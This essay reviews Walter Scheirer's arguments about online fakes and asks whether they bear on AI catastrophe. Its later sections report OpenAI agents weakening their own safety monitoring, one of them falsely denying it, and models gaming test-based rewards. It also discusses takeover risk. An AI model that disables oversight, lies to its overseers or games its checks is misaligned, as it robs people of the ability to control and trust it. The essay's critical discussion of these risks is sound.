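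The most critical review of the book, *Internet Imagination Running Amok* (Dent, 2024, The Bulwark), concentrates on such cases. Dent discusses a meme from the message board 4chan in which the COVID-19 virus mocks people who changed their lives because of it. Scheirer reads the meme as a cathartic story about frustration with the pandemic, and thinks it is superficial to call it harmful disinformation. He concedes that obviously false information occasionally leads people to take drastic action, as in the militia plot to kidnap Governor Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan. Dent replies that there are countless other examples, including the gunman who went to a Washington pizzeria because of the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, and the storming of the US Capitol.

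Dent's best example is the man who killed 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. His manifesto was full of in-jokes and deliberate misdirection. He understood the forums' humour and was writing for other insiders. The case shows that someone can understand the jokes and still become a killer. It doesn't prove that the jokes made him one, since a murderer can borrow a style from people who never influenced him.

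Becca Rothfeld's review of the book in The Washington Post is friendlier. She accepts that a small percentage of online deceptions have caused dramatic political upheaval, but still thinks Scheirer's cases show that the vast majority of internet fakes are clever and harmless pranks. Dent and Rothfeld could both be right, because a very small share of fakes may cause most of the harm. If so, we can learn little about the danger by counting harmless memes. Both reviewers also complain that parts of the book have little to do with fakery.

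Scheirer's account of the 2016 US election complicates the parody defence. He wrote in the book that Donald Trump's campaign adopted a strategy of bombarding the public with "clearly fake visual disinformation". He told IEEE Spectrum that the campaign's memes looked like parody but spread a more serious political message, which he thinks is why they were so successful. He gives no evidence in the interview that they won votes. But if he is right about what the campaign was doing, critics were right to take the memes seriously, and people who saw only a joke missed the political message.

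He says much the same about older propaganda. On the ThinkND podcast he argued that the most effective kind is plainly fake and has a terrifying message. When Soviet censors removed an executed man from a photograph, they were warning everyone else that the same could happen to them. Rothfeld mentions a photograph from which Enver Hoxha's regime in Albania erased two of his old classmates but left their shoes. A fake like this can frighten people without deceiving them, so Scheirer can't conclude that fakes are harmless just because people see through them.

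The historian Daniel Immerwahr draws a gloomier conclusion than Scheirer does from similar evidence. According to The New Yorker's *We've Been Wrong to Worry About Deepfakes (So Far)*, he thinks people are good at sensing when someone is deceiving them, and that deepfakes have had little influence because politics relies on emotion more than evidence. In a passage quoted on the publisher's page for Scheirer's book, Immerwahr grants that people learned to trust writing and painting although both are easy to falsify, but he finds something "bold, perhaps reckless" in the book's serenity.

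### Virtue before regulation

Scheirer believes the blame for harmful fakes usually belongs to the people who misuse the tools. He told IEEE Spectrum that he is in favour of telling stories, but asks, "Are you going to do it in a virtuous way?" His approach is a form of virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it shows. He takes it mainly from Catholic social teaching, though he thinks Buddhists, Confucians and secular followers of Aristotle could accept it too. He said on the podcast that a good tool helps people do their work without isolating them or serving partisan politics. If a tool fails that test, he thinks people should stop using it or build a better one.

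Scheirer wants regulation only "in very narrow cases". He sees most uses of generative AI as speech, and thinks controlling speech would be a drift towards tyranny. He expects politicians to use rules against fakes to get their opponents' satire taken down. He is also wary of using detection software at large scale, because its error rates are still high. He prefers that journalists combine it with other evidence, such as visible flaws in a picture and the account that first posted it. His caution deserves weight because he builds such software himself.

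His argument is weaker against rules that don't remove content. For example, a law requiring campaigns to label AI-made advertisements wouldn't require an official to decide what counts as satire. He also doesn't oppose all policy. Technology writer Wendy Grossman quotes the conclusion of Scheirer's book: "We've had functional policies in the past".

By 2025 he was putting some of the blame on the technology as well as its users. He said on the podcast that programmers want to keep people in virtual spaces, and that large parts of the internet probably need re-engineering. His doctoral student Louisa Conwill is working on ways to build virtue into software design.

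He has also changed his emphasis on loneliness. In the first chapter of the book, he suggests that many people are seeking relief from the strain of modern life in a simpler, virtual reality. On the podcast, he called alienation the biggest ethical concern about these technologies and blamed virtual life for much of today's loneliness. The two views are compatible if he means that small online communities like the hackers' bring people together while global platforms drive them apart. He does say he would like the internet to become more distributed, with different communities setting their own norms. But most people now come across AI fakes on the global platforms.

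### Fakes that injure without deceiving

A sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even when every viewer knows it is fake. Science Friday's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026) reported in January that Grok, the AI system on the social network X, had been generating images of real people, partly or fully undressed, without their consent.

Deepfake pornography is the main exception to Scheirer's opposition to regulation. He said on the podcast that it is obviously fake, that it increasingly targets girls in middle and high schools, and that some of it is already illegal because it depicts minors. He called the movement in Indiana and other states to get it off the internet "an excellent move" because such material serves no purpose and sends no important message. That reason is hard to reconcile with his distrust of officials who judge the value of speech. A better reason would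 be that the picture injures a particular person who never agreed to it, which would not justify restricting most political satire.

These images are also a problem for his theory. He told Nautilus that people make many online fakes to connect with one another. Boys who share a fake nude of a classmate may well be connecting with one another at her expense, so connection within a group isn't enough to make a fake benign.

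Grok is also a hard case for his view of blame. A user typed each request, but a company built the system that complied and connected it to a network where pictures spread quickly. Relying on virtue would require every user to act well, whereas the company could make its system refuse.

### Does AI output crowd out human work?

Another complaint is that so much AI material now exists that it buries what people make. Scheirer's example of the Greek pots partly answers this, since Athenian workshops also produced them on a huge scale and scholars now treasure them. On the podcast, he doubted that image generators were very disruptive. He said they might replace some low-level graphic design, but Adobe's software already came with stock pictures for designers to modify. As of March 2025, he had seen no evidence that chatbots were displacing clerical workers.

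The pots are not a close parallel, though. A painter had to decorate each one, which limited the supply, and a household had to want it. One person with an image generator can publish thousands of pictures without caring whether anybody wants them. Scheirer defends memes because they are creative and say something about the community that shares them. Text or pictures generated in bulk to fill a feed may do neither, and come much closer to what Frankfurt called bullshit. Scheirer saw part of the problem himself, writing in his first chapter that companies improve their products with data that people have already altered, so that each improvement "pushes us further into a hallucinatory realm".

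Grossman shares Scheirer's optimism that people adapt, and points out that nobody now would fall for the images that looked real in the early days of photography. But she objects to the waste. Every scientific paper retracted for faked data has used up public money and researchers' time, including the time of anyone who tried to build on it. She adds that better detection of chatbot text does not reduce the energy, water and labour used to train the models and run the data centres.

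## What does he say about AI catastrophe, and does it hold?

Scheirer has published very little about AI catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The first chapter of his 2023 book has two paragraphs on how powerful AI is, and a later chapter is about AI systems that supposedly predict the future. He doesn't seem to have said anything publicly about extinction or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Anyone who cites him against the fear of catastrophe is extending an argument he made about something else.

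### Two paragraphs and a chapter

In the first chapter, Scheirer asks how powerful AI has become and answers that there is "much fear, uncertainty, and doubt around this question". He cites the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century is about one in ten. Scheirer does not discuss Ord's reasons. In the computer industry, "fear, uncertainty and doubt" is also the name of an old sales tactic of spreading vague worries about a rival's product. Scheirer may have meant the phrase as a jab at Ord, or he may have meant only that people disagree.

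Scheirer writes that the success of neural networks at labelling pictures led to the "mistaken popular notion" that computer scientists had a viable model of general intelligence. He says they were building "perceptual systems, not cognitive ones". Such systems reproduce parts of human sight and hearing, but not reasoning or consciousness. He still finds the engineering "absolutely astounding".

In this chapter, Scheirer comes closest to discussing a machine with its own purposes when he turns to William Gibson's novel *Count Zero* (1986), in which AIs appear to people as Haitian voodoo gods. He uses the novel to show how myth and technology could mix online, and does not ask whether such machines could exist.

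Chapter 7, "Dreams of a Clairvoyant AI", is about generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces pictures while a second learns to distinguish them from real photographs. The competition improves both until the pictures look real. According to the publisher's summary, the results so impressed computer scientists that some made "astonishing claims" about the networks' power to predict. Scheirer asks whether to believe an AI's stories about the future or to treat them as myths. There is good reason to doubt them, since a network trained on old pictures can show a plausible future but can't determine which plausible future will happen. But that is a reason to distrust predictions made by machines, whereas Ord makes his own predictions about what machines will do, without relying on an image generator.

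Outside the book, Scheirer talks about AI as a tool. *From the Future* (2023), in Notre Dame's student newspaper, The Observer, describes software he helped build to transcribe Latin manuscripts from the Abbey Library of St. Gall in Switzerland. The program learned from pages that scholars had already transcribed. He also hoped to trace how ideas come into and go out of fashion across thousands of books, more than anyone could read. In both projects, the program helps answer a scholar's question.

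The links page for Scheirer's book lists one other title that looks relevant, "The Human in AI", from the Christian magazine Comment. The page doesn't name the article's author and mixes Scheirer's own writing with other people's reviews, so the title isn't evidence of his views.

His silence on catastrophe matters for his recent work on who should control AI. In the 2025 round table on open source AI, he argued that how open a model is should depend on a community's needs. But a company cannot take back a model's parameters once it has published them. Publishing them spreads power more widely, but if some models could do catastrophic harm, it also spreads the danger to people outside the community who had no say in the decision.

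### The argument a reader has to finish

Scheirer's remarks suggest an argument against fearing catastrophe, though he has never set it out. He states or strongly implies these parts of it:

1. Experts predicted disaster from deepfakes, and the disaster did not come.
2. Media forensics specialists often relied on myths to raise alarm about altered images.
3. AI systems perceive but do not reason, so nobody has a viable model of general intelligence.
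4. Technology is a tool, and the harm usually comes from people who misuse it.

A reader has to supply the rest:

5. AI will go on lacking the ability to reason.
6. A system that cannot reason cannot take control from people or wipe them out.
7. Warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated in the way that warnings about deepfakes were.

AI researchers can be compared with the forensics specialists, because both groups helped to build what they warn about. In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement, quoted by Brookings, that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A cynic can reply that a company that calls its product dangerous is also advertising how powerful it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that the race to build superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, answer the cynic in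 *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They say that arguing about executives' schemes can't establish whether AI is deadly.

They are right, although motives do affect how far a listener should trust a warning he cannot check. The cynical explanation also fits some signatories badly. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google that same month over his fears, so he is unlikely to have been promoting its products.

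### Can machines only perceive?

Most of the argument depends on the claim that AI perceives but does not reason, and that claim is out of date. It never fitted Scheirer's own example, GPT-3, very well, because writing text is not a kind of perception. A sceptic could still say at the time that GPT-3 was imitating the surface of human writing without reasoning.

That is much harder to say now. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps, found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method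 after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen it. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents still had to turn the method into a complete proof, which they could not have done with skill at recognising pictures alone.

Scheirer mentions consciousness together with reasoning, and nobody has shown that these systems are conscious. His defenders could fall back on that point, but the case for fearing a catastrophe doesn't depend on consciousness, because a machine that plans well could do the same damage whether or not it feels anything.

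His more modest claim, that deep learning had not reproduced all the competencies of human intelligence, still holds. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. These limits are some comfort, but much less than an inability to reason would be.

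### From reasoning to catastrophe

If machines could not reason, they presumably could not take over. Scheirer's claim that they can't reason fails, so it can't rule out a takeover, but its failure doesn't show that catastrophe is likely. An AI would also have to pursue something people don't want and have enough power to keep going when they tried to stop it. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, by contrast, were doing what OpenAI had asked.

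Other agents have not done what their developers wanted. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later it described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

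None of this was close to a catastrophe. OpenAI also chose which cases to publish, and a count of failures means little without the number of tasks that went well. But the cases are a real problem for the view that AI is a tool people misuse, because nobody had told these agents to weaken the monitoring. One can blame OpenAI for building them, and Scheirer's virtue ethics could easily be extended to developers, but good character isn't enough if developers can't explain what their own system did.

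### Harmless fakes and machines that act

The political images that Scheirer's laboratory collected included "no deepfakes", but a record of harmless fakes is little evidence about systems that act by themselves. A fake picture has no effect until somebody believes it or passes it on, and people may instead laugh, check it or lose interest. An agent that can run commands on a computer can have effects without anyone believing or sharing what it produces.

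Fakes are also common and mostly do little harm, so people can count them and learn from their mistakes. Extinction can happen only once, and its absence so far is weak evidence of safety, because anyone alive to check would find that it hadn't happened, however great the danger had been. To judge the risk, researchers have to rely on smaller failures and on what they know about how the systems work.

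The failed forecasts about deepfakes show that people who understand a technology can badly misjudge its effect on society, so a list of eminent signatories doesn't settle the matter. But experts can also underestimate a technology, as Scheirer did if he expected AI to stay limited to perception.

Scheirer's evidence would bear directly on catastrophe if an AI needed to deceive people to gain control. Even then, fake pictures are probably the wrong kind of deception to study. The agent that denied weakening its monitoring made a false statement to the people responsible for it, and jokes shared among strangers are poor evidence of how often such statements succeed in deceiving.

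### Christiano and the sceptics

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that the warning is based on how models are trained. Training rewards them for high scores, not for helping people, and they are learning to game the grading. For example, a model might earn a reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. If it finds a way to pass without writing a working program, it earns the same reward, and training makes it more likely to cheat again.

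Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, would object to the step from there to a takeover. According to Intelligibberish's *A Georgia Tech Researcher Says AI Apocalypse Fears Are Misplaced* (2026), he argues that computer scientists are not qualified to predict what will happen to societies, and that claims of existential risk rest on unexamined assumptions. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, complains that some AI safety circles treat the arrival of superintelligence as "an article of faith". He imagines a geneticist who assumes that scientists will soon bring back the dinosaurs. Colleagues would demand a specific reason, and would laugh if the geneticist said only that genetics is moving fast.

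Together these objections make a better case than Scheirer's, because they don't depend on AI being stupid. A sceptic can accept that models reason and cheat on tests, and still ask how a cheating model could take control of armies, power stations and governments while people are trying to stop it. Christiano's expertise covers the cheating much better than it covers such a takeover. "High risk" is also a judgement, not a measurement.

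However, Mueller's point about qualifications applies equally to computer scientists who offer reassurance, including Scheirer. Newport's dinosaur comparison isn't quite fair, because less capable AI systems already exist, while geneticists haven't produced even a small dinosaur. A gap in the argument for catastrophe is a reason to doubt a confident forecast, but it doesn't show that the danger is negligible.

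Other sceptics say that talk of extinction distracts from worse problems. One is the philosopher Shannon Vallor, whose earlier work Scheirer cites in his first chapter. According to Comment's review of her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), she sees AI as a mirror of recorded human thought. She fears "moral deskilling", in which people hand their moral reasoning to machines and lose the ability through lack of practice. She also mocked the idea of a threat from systems that "can't think their way out of a paper bag". That description no longer fits AI, but her main worry still holds, since people have more reason to hand over their thinking to a machine that does it well.

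Vallor also objects that effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good, let speculative threats to huge future populations outweigh the needs of people alive now. That is a fair complaint against some of them, but it doesn't apply to Christiano, because a takeover within three years would affect people alive now.

A 2023 Noema article argued that alarm about AI catastrophe distracts from more pressing risks, including surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. That argument fits awkwardly with Scheirer's view that people exaggerate the threat of disinformation as well. It is also an argument about priorities, and a danger can be real even if it distracts from other problems.

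### Is "moral panic" a fair charge?

Other people call the fear of AI a moral panic, but Scheirer does not. Currier, who runs a blog on ethics and technology, quotes a 2025 article by Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Noble wrote that generative AI was "spurring the kind of tech panics we've seen before". She was referring to copyright, and described worries about labour and misinformation as serious.

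The term "moral panic" comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen, who studied the alarm over mods and rockers, rival youth groups in post-war Britain. As Watters summarises his account in *Moral Panic, Moral Imagination*, society marks a group as deviant, the mass media magnify the threat, and "moral entrepreneurs" such as clergy, politicians and accredited experts denounce it. Some of this fits AI, since many accredited experts are warning about it. But the young people Cohen called "folk devils" had little power, whereas AI comes from some of the richest companies in the world, and some of the people warning about it built it.

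Watters, who writes critically about technology in education, objects that people now use the charge to dismiss others without answering them, by casting anyone with a moral objection as a reactionary and implying that they are against science. She is right that this often happens. The charge can still be true in a particular case, but whoever makes it has to show that the alarm is out of proportion to the threat.

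It is very hard to show that alarm about AI catastrophe is disproportionate. A one per cent chance of killing all eight billion people means an expected loss of 80 million lives, so a good deal of alarm would be proportionate even if the catastrophe probably never came. A critic therefore has to argue that the chance is far smaller, and Scheirer's only argument of that kind was that AI cannot reason. But the same arithmetic can make almost anything frightening if someone invents a probability, so people who give warnings also need to justify the probabilities they use.

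A charge of panic can also become outdated as the technology changes. Currier quotes a February 2023 article in which Susan Kennedy, of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, called the reaction to ChatGPT in schools a moral panic. She argued in part that ChatGPT was "not all that impressive" and hardly better than older ways of cheating. Whatever its merits at the time, that argument depended on ChatGPT staying the same.

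People who call the alarm over AI a panic usually appeal to history, saying that every new medium causes one. Andrew Heisel checked this claim against the history of the telephone for The New York Times in March 2026. In the passage Currier reproduces, Heisel says he reviewed more than 40,000 articles, including every headline in a newspaper database that mentioned the telephone in its first 30 years, and found no evidence of panic. People evidently don't panic about every new technology, so a critic can't dismiss the alarm over AI as a reflex. But one calm reception doesn't show that the alarm is justified, and newspapers may have missed fears that people expressed in private.

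Scheirer has a personal reason to be careful with the phrase "moral panic". Watters asks what those who shout it make of Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* warns that AI can deskill workers and subject them to automated surveillance, and that the growing power of digital systems could lead to "new atrocities". The passages she discusses are about human dignity and work, not a machine takeover, but they belong to the Catholic social teaching from which Scheirer takes much of his ethics.
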